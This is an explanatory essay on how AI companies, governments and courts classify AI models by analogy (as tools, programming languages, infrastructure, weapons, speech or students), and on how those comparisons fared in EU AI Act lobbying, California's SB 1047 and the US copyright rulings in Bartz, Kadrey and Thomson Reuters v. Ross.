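# Tool, language, infrastructure, weapon or speech: how AI companies classify their models in policy disputes, and how the comparisons fared

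## How a comparison puts an AI model in a legal category

AI companies, their critics and governments often argue about regulation by comparing an AI model to something the law already covers, such as a tool, a road network, a weapon or a newspaper. In November 2023, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, compared language models to the programming language C. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch argued that governments ban malware written in C but don't ban C itself.

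Mensch used the comparison to argue against legal duties that the EU's negotiators were considering for companies that build models. Days later, the governments of Germany, France and Italy also rejected the European Parliament's push to regulate models. They proposed that the makers regulate themselves, with stricter rules for companies offering "high-risk" applications (Fortune, 2023). Their agreement with Mensch is not evidence that the comparison persuaded them.

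### Analogy, metaphor and definition

Mensch's argument is a categorical analogy, a comparison meant to place an AI model in an existing legal class so that the rules for that class apply to the model or, as Mensch hoped, so that no rules do. The familiar thing, here C, is the source of the comparison, and the model is its target. Any two things are alike in some way, so the argument depends on a relevant similarity, a shared property that explains why the law treats the source as it does. For example, C and a language model both run on computers, but this similarity isn't relevant because it doesn't explain why C has no regulator.

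A loose metaphor has no legal consequences. Critics who call a language model a "stochastic parrot" mean that it strings words together without understanding them, and the label doesn't change which laws apply to it. The word "tool" can be a loose metaphor or part of a legal argument. According to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, scholars who studied the EU AI Act found bland metaphors such as "journey", "war" and "tool". A passing mention of AI as a tool doesn't change anyone's duties. But duties would change if lawmakers accepted the argument that a model is a tool and that its users must therefore answer for what they do with it.

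Statutory definitions list features. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A court applying this definition checks for those features and need not ask what the system resembles. Drafters make comparisons earlier, when they choose which existing body of law to build on. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces much of the Act to product safety law, which requires checks before a product goes on sale.

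### Models, systems and the people who answer for them

Much of the argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system. A model is the trained set of numerical parameters that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a model plus the interface, instructions and software that make it usable. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. According to Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

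Article 3 of the EU AI Act contains 68 definitions, including one for "general-purpose AI model" but none for "AI model" on its own. A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. Earlier drafts used the term "foundation model". The most capable of these models can carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk to things like public health or security, and their makers have extra duties.

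The Act then distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model, a second builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of it, and a supermarket chain uses the tool. The first company is the provider of a model, the second is the provider of a system, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer.

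Use-based regulation governs what people do with an AI system, which in this example is screening applicants. A company would have no duties merely for having trained the model. According to TIME's summary of his position on the Act, Mensch thought lawmakers should regulate how others use general-purpose models but not the models themselves.

The Act as amended to July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, still defines provider, deployer and general-purpose AI model. The European Commission has also declined to treat AI agents as a new category, because it considers the existing definitions of system and model sufficient to cover them.

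The line between model and system is less clear in practice than the Act suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which were derivative or vague. The paper also describes disputes in which the line determined who was at fault or what a remedy could cover. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It found them at fault, and not the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. That remedy applied to the system, although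 the data may have remained in the model.

### How a comparison takes effect

*AI is Like…* (2023), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the fullest account of how comparisons influence technology law. Maas separates five stages. In the first, comparisons affect what people invent and fund. In the early 2000s, for example, describing the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested. In the second, comparisons affect which scholars study a technology's impacts and what methods they use. In the third, they help set the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines succeeded partly by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, an approach that later worked less well against "killer robots".

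The fourth stage is policymaking, where a comparison draws attention to some problems and remedies and away from others. If officials think of AI as a product, product safety law may seem the obvious way to regulate it, and they may overlook risks that arise during development or harms to fundamental rights that no consumer would report as a defect. The fifth stage is the legislative and judicial response. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the programs sophisticated collage tools holding compressed copies of their work. Others answered that such a program is closer to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, and measuring a picture, unlike copying it, may not be a matter for copyright law.

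One experiment that Maas cites suggests that a metaphor can shift people's policy preferences without reversing them. In 2011 researchers described crime to some participants as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". A majority of both groups preferred law-and-order responses, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more weight on measures resembling public health policy.

In the later stages of Maas's scheme, a comparison can affect the law on AI models by three routes: it can help decide whether an issue gets on the agenda, it can guide the drafting of a statutory definition, or a judge can adopt it in a ruling. Procurement contracts are a fourth route, which the scheme leaves out. When a government buys access to a model, the contract can settle who controls its use without involving a legislature or court. In May 2026, when defence made up 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's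 revenue, Mensch told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business" when the customer is a defence buyer. A supplier who takes that view is selling the model as a tool and leaving the buyer to decide what it is for.

### Two precedents from the internet

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in a passage quoted by Maas, observes that "information superhighway" suggested a national network, publicly funded and subject to federal rules. "Cyberspace" suggested a separate place, and Johnson and Post took that literally enough to argue that a boundary of screens and passwords marked off a distinct territory, which needed its own law and could create it. Cohen and Blavin (2002), in *Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith*, argued that the succession of such metaphors had constrained and determined the development of internet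 law.

The claim that the superhighway comparison "determined" the outcome is strong and hard to check. The effect of comparing search engines to newspaper editors is easier to trace.

*First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (2012), by the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk, argued that the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protects search results. Google had commissioned the paper, and Volokh said in it that he had written it "as an advocate, and not as a disinterested academic". In 2014 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, decided *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*. Pro-democracy writers had sued the Chinese search company Baidu for $16 million, saying that it blocked their work from its results in the United States.

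Furman began with two Supreme Court decisions. One struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from politicians they criticised, and the other let parade organisers refuse a group whose message they did not want to convey. Quoting Volokh and Falk, Furman then compared ranking search results to an editor choosing which wire stories to run and where to put them. On this argument, it didn't matter that software did the ranking, because engineers had written their own judgments about relevance into it.

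Some scholars instead wanted search engines treated like cable operators. The Supreme Court had given cable operators weaker protection in a 1994 case, partly because it saw them as conduits for other people's speech. Judge Furman left that debate open. He dismissed the suit on the narrower ground that the plaintiffs could hardly call Baidu a neutral conduit when their own complaint was that it chose what to suppress.

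The law firm Mayer Brown (2014), where Falk was a partner, pointed out that the opinion cited the paper twelve times, although the firm had no client in the case. Baidu's lawyers had not cited the paper; the judge found it in the literature. Its comparison, which another company had paid for, helped Baidu win.

### The five comparisons

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from "black box" and "alien" to "the new electricity", and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for or what it does to society. The list is not exhaustive, and it has no entry for a programming language or for speech. Most of the 55 never come before a lawmaker as a request for particular treatment. Five comparisons do so regularly:

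- A model is a tool. Model makers such as Mistral use this to place responsibility on the companies that build applications, as Mensch did in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).
- A model is a programming language. This is Mensch's more specific version, and it seeks an exemption for models from new rules.
- A model is infrastructure. Companies and governments use this to justify subsidy and public investment; Mistral AI calls for public and private money to build European AI infrastructure.
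- A model is a weapon. Governments and people worried about catastrophic risk use this to support export controls, licensing or international inspection.
- A model's design or output is speech. Developers in the United States use this to claim First Amendment protection against liability and disclosure rules, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done in suits against California and Colorado.

Researchers and governments also compare AI to other things. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), approaches drawn from nuclear governance appear dominant in proposals that deal with global catastrophic risk and international security. Governments sometimes act in ways that fit a category without naming it. In August 2026, Nolan reported in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that Washington had cut off access to a leading American model,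 which is roughly how a state handles a controlled good. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues find that the EU, the United States and China have each classified AI in several ways at once, including as infrastructure and as an intermediary. They call this habit an "analogy trap" and want certain advanced systems recognised as a new kind of actor in society. Their proposal also relies on a comparison, since they model the new actor on states and enterprises.

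AI companies also use comparisons against their rivals. The Decoder reported that Mensch warned the French army not to let Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, scan its code, because the resulting dependency would be nearly impossible to reverse. People usually have this worry about foreign-controlled infrastructure. Mensch has also described models as something like a programming language and as a product whose use is the customer's affair, but he describes a competitor's model as a strategic dependency.

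A company that changes its comparison between disputes may be opportunistic and still be right each time, because the law often puts one thing in several classes to settle different legal questions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give the example of digital assets such as Bitcoin, which in the United States can count as property for tax purposes, as commodities for one regulator, and as securities if they meet a further test.

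### What it means for a comparison to survive scrutiny

A comparison survives or fails when an institution with the power to decide has to act on it. Applause at a conference does not count, and neither does repetition in the press. There are four possible outcomes:

1. Written into binding law or a ruling: a legislature or court adopted the comparison and gave it the consequence its advocates wanted.
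2. Accepted in part: the institution adopted it for some models, uses or duties and refused it for others, or left the broader claim open.
3. Rejected: the institution considered the comparison and declined to act on it.
4. Not yet tested: no institution has had to decide.

The newspaper comparison in the Baidu case belongs under the second heading. Baidu won outright, but Furman limited the ruling to a search engine accused of deliberately selecting results on political grounds, and did not decide whether all search results get the same protection.

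Whether a comparison succeeds in law is a separate question from whether it is sound. Maas holds that an analogy cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That seems right for comparisons to parrots and black boxes. But a categorical analogy includes a claim about why the law treats the source as it does, and that claim can be false even when a court accepts it. Courts also depend on what the parties put before them. For example, the writers suing Baidu never cited the cable television case, the obvious precedent for giving search engines weaker protection.

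## How to test an argument from analogy

A categorical analogy is easier to check once someone writes it out in four steps:

1. The source has property P.
2. Rule R applies to the source because it has P.
3. The target has P.
4. So R should apply to the target.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from British law. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a consumer fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that manufacturers must take reasonable care when carelessness could foreseeably hurt a consumer who had no chance to inspect the product first. In 1941 a court extended this duty by analogy to engineers whose negligent repairs had made a lift collapse. But another court refused to apply it to the case of a workman injured by a defective crane,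 because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

| | Ginger beer | Lift repair | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness could foreseeably hurt someone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That person had no chance to inspect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty of care | Yes | Yes, by analogy | No |

The courts grouped the lift with the bottle of ginger beer because the two shared the property that had justified the duty, even though the lift looks much more like a crane.

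### Similarities between things and links within them

The table shows two kinds of relation that Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, distinguished in 1966. Horizontal relations are similarities between the source and the target, such as the fact that neither the drinker nor the lift passenger could inspect the thing that hurt them. Vertical relations hold within a single column. For example, the drinker's inability to inspect the bottle is part of the reason for the manufacturer's duty. People who argue by analogy tend to dwell on horizontal relations because they are vivid and easy to list, but the conclusion depends on the vertical ones.

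The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in which the horizontal relations match perfectly but don't support an inference. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do.

Extra similarities can even make an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the comparison supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars today.

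Hesse set three conditions for analogies in science. The source and target must share observable features, the features within each must be causally related, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. Physicists developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a fluid, but on Hesse's account the comparison became unacceptable under the third condition once they discovered that heat is not conserved. The requirement of a causal link is too strict even for science. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, after listing twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no causal connection between those features and an attraction to points. In law, the link is usually a court's or legislature's reason for making a rule, which isn't a cause in Hesse's sense.

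Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, accepts links of many kinds. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposed that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that is capable of generalization. This gives two requirements:

- Prior association: the proposer states how, in the source, the shared property is connected to the conclusion.
- Potential for generalization: there is reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

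Suppose you know that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and you guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. Bartha would test the guess by listing the assumptions used in the proof about squares and checking whether any of them fails in three dimensions, rather than by counting the ways in which squares resemble cubes.

A company that compares its model to something unregulated, without saying why that thing is unregulated, has not met the requirement of prior association. A reader can spot this gap before examining the model. Judge Anne Conway made a similar demand in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), where she wrote that constitutional protection for a chatbot depended on how the chatbot resembled protected media, not on whether it did.

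An analogy that meets both requirements still proves little by itself. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran points out that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them in areas they don't yet understand well enough for anything more definitive. AI regulation is one of those areas.

### What legal scholars add

Judges have to decide cases even when no one understands the subject. In *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), the American law professor Cass Sunstein described how they reason from an earlier case to a new one without a full theory of the law in question. They need a principle that covers both cases, but it can be modest. One judge may think negligence law exists to deter carelessness and another that it exists to compensate victims, yet both can agree that the lift case should be decided like the ginger beer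 case. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". It lets people who disagree about fundamentals settle a dispute and still treat similar cases alike.

Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI applies this idea to new technology. Extending an old rule by analogy often takes less work than writing a new one, and it avoids reopening compromises that legislators struggled to reach. Analogy is most attractive in international law, where treaties are slow to amend and many governments may prefer to fit something like cyberwar under norms they already have. The review also cites a psychological explanation from the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, who argues that people see a new technology through whatever familiar example comes to mind and feel more comfortable with existing law.

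A shallow agreement is risky because nobody may have checked the reason behind it. *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996), by the legal philosopher Scott Brewer, breaks a legal analogy into three steps. First, a judge guesses at a rule that would explain the earlier cases. The judge then checks the rule against other cases and against the reasons for having it, and revises it if it gives the wrong results. Finally, the judge applies the rule to the new case by ordinary deduction. Brewer calls the rule an "analogy-warranting rule" because without it the comparison gives no reason to reach the conclusion. In the ginger beer case, a first guess might be that manufacturers owe care to everyone who uses their products. That rule would wrongly cover the workman and his crane, so a judge would add the condition that the user had no chance to inspect the product.

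A fair test of an analogy has to allow for the answer that none of the available classes fits. Rebecca Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) considers whether lawyers could treat weapons that select their own targets as ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers or animals used in war. Every comparison misleads. For example, treating such a system as an ordinary weapon obscures the fact that it acts without a person choosing each target, and treating it as a soldier suggests that a court could hold it responsible. Crootof concluded that analogy could not stretch the existing law far enough and that states needed new law.

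### Whether the comparison does any work

One objection to Brewer's account is that if a single rule covers both the ginger beer and the lift, a judge can apply it to the lift directly, so the comparison with the ginger beer adds nothing.

The objection has a long history. In an example from Aristotle, an Athenian argues that the Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was evil, so war against neighbours is evil, so war between Athens and its neighbour Thebes would be evil too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "war against neighbours is evil" can be read as a hidden general premise. The argument is then a deduction that doesn't need the Phocian example.

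John Norton, a philosopher of science, takes a related view of analogies in science. He argues that no general logic of analogy exists, and that each good analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that the moon, like the earth, had mountains. According to Norton, the inference was justified because light and shadow behave the same way in both places. Bartha (2020) accepts that no universal formal schema exists for such reasoning.

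But somebody has to find the rule first. Norton's account works well when people already know the common fact, and less well when they are still looking for it. The Lords stated their principle while deciding a dispute about one bottle, and later courts worked out its limits by comparing lifts and cranes with the bottle. Aristotle also described a second form, the argument from likeness, and recommended it against a sceptical opponent, who may admit that two cases are alike while refusing to accept any general principle. Similarly, legislators who would never agree on a theory of liability can agree that two cases are alike.

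Comparisons help people discover and test a rule, even if the rule is what justifies the result. Either way, anyone who asks for a legal consequence in a policy dispute should be able to state the rule by the end of the argument, because an advocate who can't is relying on resemblance alone.

### Five questions

These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any categorical analogy:

1. Which legal consequence does the proposer want? "AI is the new electricity" can't be tested until someone says whether it is an argument for subsidies, safety standards or price controls.
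2. Which property of the source justifies that consequence? The answer is the link that Bartha wants stated and the rule that Brewer wants defended.
3. Does the model have that property, and what is the evidence? The property may belong to the whole AI system and not to the model inside it.
4. Which differences matter to the purpose of the rule? A striking difference may be irrelevant, and a dull one may be decisive.
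5. What else would follow, and would the proposer accept it? Legal classes come with burdens as well as benefits.

Many comparisons fail the question about legal consequences, but some don't need to pass it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviewed 43 works, found that scholars often use nuclear history to supply vocabulary, to warn about policies that failed, or to make ambitious proposals thinkable. These uses don't require AI to be much like a nuclear weapon, but a proposal to copy a nuclear rule directly does.

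### Is training a model like teaching a student?

AI companies train models on books, often without the authors' permission. According to the Authors Guild, which represents writers, the companies frequently argue that this is no different from using books to teach people, who then write their own books.

In the United States, the argument comes up in copyright law, which generally forbids copying a protected work without permission but excuses "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on its market. When they consider purpose, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different aim.

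Two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on the question two days apart in June 2025. William Alsup decided the motion in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in which three authors had sued the company that makes the Claude chatbot. Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. Both companies won on training, but the judges disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a student.

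People have used this comparison to reach three different conclusions. The companies want courts to ignore competition from the text a model produces, just as they would ignore competition from a former student. The authors in *Bartz* argued that they should be able to forbid the training of Claude's models because it was like training a person to read and write. In *Kadrey*, law professors supporting the authors argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading one, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose and the use was not transformative.

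The comparison alone therefore favours neither side. The judges disagreed over the version that the companies prefer, which concerns the effect on the market.

**The property.** Nobody thinks a novelist should be able to sue a school for producing rival novelists. There are at least three possible reasons.

One reason, which Alsup gave, is that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition as such. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works. Copyright leaves readers free to absorb themes, ideas and stylistic tricks from books, as they always have.

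Another possible reason is that one student does little damage. Chhabria held that the main purpose of copyright law is to preserve the incentive for human beings to create. A school that teaches thirty children to write barely affects that incentive.

The US Copyright Office released its report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, in May 2025. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *US Copyright Office report part 3 generative AI training*, the report rejected the comparison with human learning because copyright's exclusive rights are based on the assumption that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own perspectives. The report doesn't bind courts, and its standing is uncertain. In July 2025, HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* observed that the Office had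 issued only a "pre-publication" version, and that no final one had followed the Trump administration's firing of the Librarian of Congress.

The clearest evidence concerns memory. Anthropic copied each book it selected in at least four ways: as a working file, as a cleaned file, as a sequence of numerical tokens, and in whatever form the trained model retained it. Alsup assumed in the authors' favour, without making a finding, that the models had memorised books so completely that they could have recited them almost word for word. But the authors did not claim that any user had received infringing text, because Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public. On those assumed facts, the AI system behaved like a well-read student, but the comparison fits the model inside it less well because that model had kept nearly complete copies of the books.

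Meta had trained Llama itself not to repeat its sources. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract memorised text and never got more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60 percent of tests with the Llama model most prone to repetition. So the evidence for a student-like memory was better in *Kadrey*, although testing what a model will repeat only indirectly measures what it has stored.

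Companies also say that training takes only what copyright does not protect. Adobe told the Copyright Office that a model learns facts such as how many fingers a human hand has, and Meta said that training identifies patterns of language without extracting protected expression. Chhabria did not accept this for books. He reasoned that writers express ideas through word choice and word order, so statistics about them are a product of that expression. Alsup also accepted that Anthropic had chosen books for the quality of their writing. Neither point distinguishes a model from a student, who also learns style from good prose.

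Training a model does differ in scale from teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria described a product with which one person could generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. Alsup did not dispute this, and assumed for the purposes of his ruling that training would lead to an explosion of competing works.

Whether a difference between two cases matters can depend on the legal rule. Alsup and Chhabria were both willing to suppose that competing works would multiply, but they disagreed about the law. If copyright offers no protection from lawful competition, it makes no legal difference whether there is one new competitor or a million. But if the law leaves schools alone because each student does so little harm, the number is decisive. Chhabria therefore called Alsup's comparison an "inapt analogy" and said that teaching children to write was "not remotely like"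 building a product that generates competing works.

Chhabria had also used scale in Meta's favour. When he considered the purpose of the copying, he answered law professors who said that training was like reading by pointing to two differences. A model learns by predicting missing words, checking its guesses and repeating the exercise billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. And Meta was building a tool that anyone could use, which could multiply creative expression far more than teaching individuals does. Both differences suggested that the use was transformative. But when he considered the market, the same power to multiply expression counted against AI companies. Whether a difference helps or hurts a company's case depends on which rule is at issue, and a list of differences between models and people can't show that.

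Meta and some law professors supporting it argued that market harm should count only if a model's output itself infringes copyright. Chhabria replied that someone who buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one by a person has still substituted one for the other. He thought courts had rarely needed to consider this kind of indirect substitution because earlier cases usually compared one original with one later work.

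Everyone agrees that authors can't sue schools, but both judges' reasons explain that equally well, so the schoolchildren example doesn't settle which judge was right. Alsup needed separate support for his view that copyright law doesn't protect authors from this kind of competition, and he cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 appeals court decision that let a company copy a console maker's code to make compatible games. Chhabria answered that the company in *Sega* had copied the code only to reach its functional parts, whereas models write better because they have trained on authors' creative expression. Courts could argue that legal question without mentioning children. Chhabria has the better case on the comparison itself, because Alsup's version works only for someone who already accepts his reason for the rule.

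Chhabria's theory, which he called market dilution, still needs evidence. He wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which models exist but have not trained on copyrighted books, since a model trained only on older, unprotected books might also flood the market. He also thought AI-written books probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales but could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered no evidence of it for their own books. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Meta therefore won even though the judge rejected the comparison.

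One test of an analogy is what else would follow from it. If training a model is like teaching a student, the developer should have to get its books lawfully, as students do. Alsup noted that readers may have to pay for a text in the first place, and he applied the point to Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, including copies it had decided not to use for training. He refused to excuse that library as fair use and left it for trial. Anthropic's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a research purpose doesn't entitle anyone to "go and take any textbook you want".

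Chhabria treated the downloads more leniently because he judged them by their eventual purpose, training. Meta (2026) argued in a June court filing that the two rulings don't conflict, since Anthropic had built a general library while Meta had used its downloads only to develop its models. But students aren't free to take books, so a company that defends training by comparing it to study will find it awkward to claim that freedom.

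The authors who sued in *Bartz* fared worse on the same question. If training's resemblance to learning let them forbid it, they could also charge people each time they reread or remembered a book, which Alsup called "unthinkable".

A company that compares its models to students in one dispute and to tools in another has to say which property of the model matters in each, because a student, unlike a tool, is responsible for what she writes.

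### Later rulings

Courts have accepted the comparison in part. The district judge in *Bartz* relied on it, while the one in *Kadrey* rejected it when it came to market effects. Neither ruling binds other courts.

On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a startup. Ross had developed a competing AI tool for legal research using material derived from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first from a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the judges called it an "ordinary copyright case".

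How *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* applies to chatbots is disputed. Alsup had already distinguished the trial court's ruling in that case because Ross's product found existing court opinions and did not write anything new. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the opposite view on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

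The *Kadrey* plaintiffs have asked for an early appeal only on whether downloading pirated books can ever be fair use. Meta, which opposed the request, said in its filing that the plaintiffs had reserved the market dilution dispute for an appeal after final judgment. Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in that part of the case.

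## The model as a tool or a programming language

When lawmakers propose safety duties, AI companies have compared a model to a tool. They want most or all of those duties to fall on the people and businesses that use a model rather than on the company that made it. Companies that defend their use of books in court compare a model to a student instead.

### A model with no purpose of its own

The EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, sorted AI by use and kept its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants. Some systems have both risky and harmless uses. Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) gives the example of a restaurant that buys a text analysis service. Scanning customer reviews for praise carries little risk, but scanning CVs for key words with the same service can affect applicants' fundamental rights. Microsoft added that suppliers often can't see how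 customers use their services, and asked the EU to make those closest to the affected people accountable.

*Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Google told the offices of EU commissioners in 2022 that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves. Also in 2022, Microsoft signed an industry letter arguing that providers can't foresee everything others will build on their software. In March 2023 it asked the European Commission for regulation focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes published in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a critical account of the industry's lobbying.

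OpenAI made its case in a seven-page white paper that it sent to EU officials in September 2022, about two months before it released ChatGPT. TIME published the paper the following June. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the language model it was then selling, though it accepted that customers could use it for high-risk purposes. OpenAI would not support a customer who wanted GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support one who wanted suggested wording for a job advertisement that a person would then review.

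At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. A general-purpose model has no purpose of its own.
2. Whether it is dangerous depends on what somebody does with it.
3. Whoever applies the model knows the use and can control it, while the maker often can't even see it.
4. The law should place a duty on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.
5. So duties belong to whoever applies the model.

The fourth step explains why the law treats ordinary tools as it does. A company that makes hammers can't know which buyer will hit someone, and couldn't stop it anyway. The comparison therefore depends on the maker lacking knowledge and control, so a model maker that has both can't rely on it.

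OpenAI's white paper is good evidence that some model makers, unlike hammer makers, can both monitor who uses their product and change it after customers have started using it. Customers used GPT-3 over the internet while the model stayed on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI wrote that this arrangement allowed it to review sign-ups, oversee use by technical means, and catch people who repeatedly abused the service. It prohibited some uses and stopped its image generator, DALL-E, from depicting specific individuals. OpenAI also asked the EU not to require a new assessment whenever it changed a system for safety reasons, because it might need to respond quickly to problems such as new forms of hate speech.

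OpenAI accepted some responsibility for preventing misuse. EU officials were considering a clause that would exempt a general-purpose provider from high-risk duties if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses, and a second clause that would withdraw the exemption if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that the second clause would encourage providers to "turn a blind eye". It suggested exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took reasonable measures against it.

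Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now reviewed the paper for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) and summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair, since OpenAI's wording would have made the assessments and measures legal conditions of the exemption. But the conditions were loose, and a provider that met them would have escaped all the high-risk duties. They are also strange conditions for a toolmaker to offer, because a company that can meet them has the knowledge and control that toolmakers lack. Microsoft had likewise accepted in 2021 that suppliers were accountable for testing their systems and being transparent about them. Given what the companies said they could do, the fourth step supports dividing the duties between maker and user.

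The first step is sounder, but it can also support a different conclusion from the companies'. Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, agreed that large language models have no inherent use. She told Perrigo that this made them a poor fit for a law organised around uses, and that even their creators don't know everything they can do. A restaurant that buys access to a model to shortlist waiters won't know either. It may be unaware that the model marks down certain applicants because of a pattern in the training data.

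### The electric motor and California's SB 1047

The same argument came up in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of powerful models to adopt "appropriate safeguards" against critical harms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if the models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the duties applied only to developers using very large and costly amounts of computing power, which left out startups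 and academics.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticized an earlier version of the bill in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). He distinguished a technology, which people can apply in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender, electric car, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. That might reduce the number of guided bombs, but it would also eliminate blenders and dialysis machines. He concluded that safety is a property of applications, and that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

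Ng was particularly worried that a builder could be liable if someone used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. He wrote that no builder could rule out such misuse. Users had found ways around the safeguards of even the best-protected commercial models, and no one knew how to stop people from retraining a freely downloadable model to remove its safeguards.

This is a good argument against making developers guarantee that nobody will ever misuse a model. It is a weaker argument against requiring precautions, because a precaution can be worth taking even if it sometimes fails. The comparison is also a poor fit because a motor manufacturer has no control over a motor that a stranger has built into a bomb, whereas the liability the Los Angeles Times described concerned models their developers still directly controlled.

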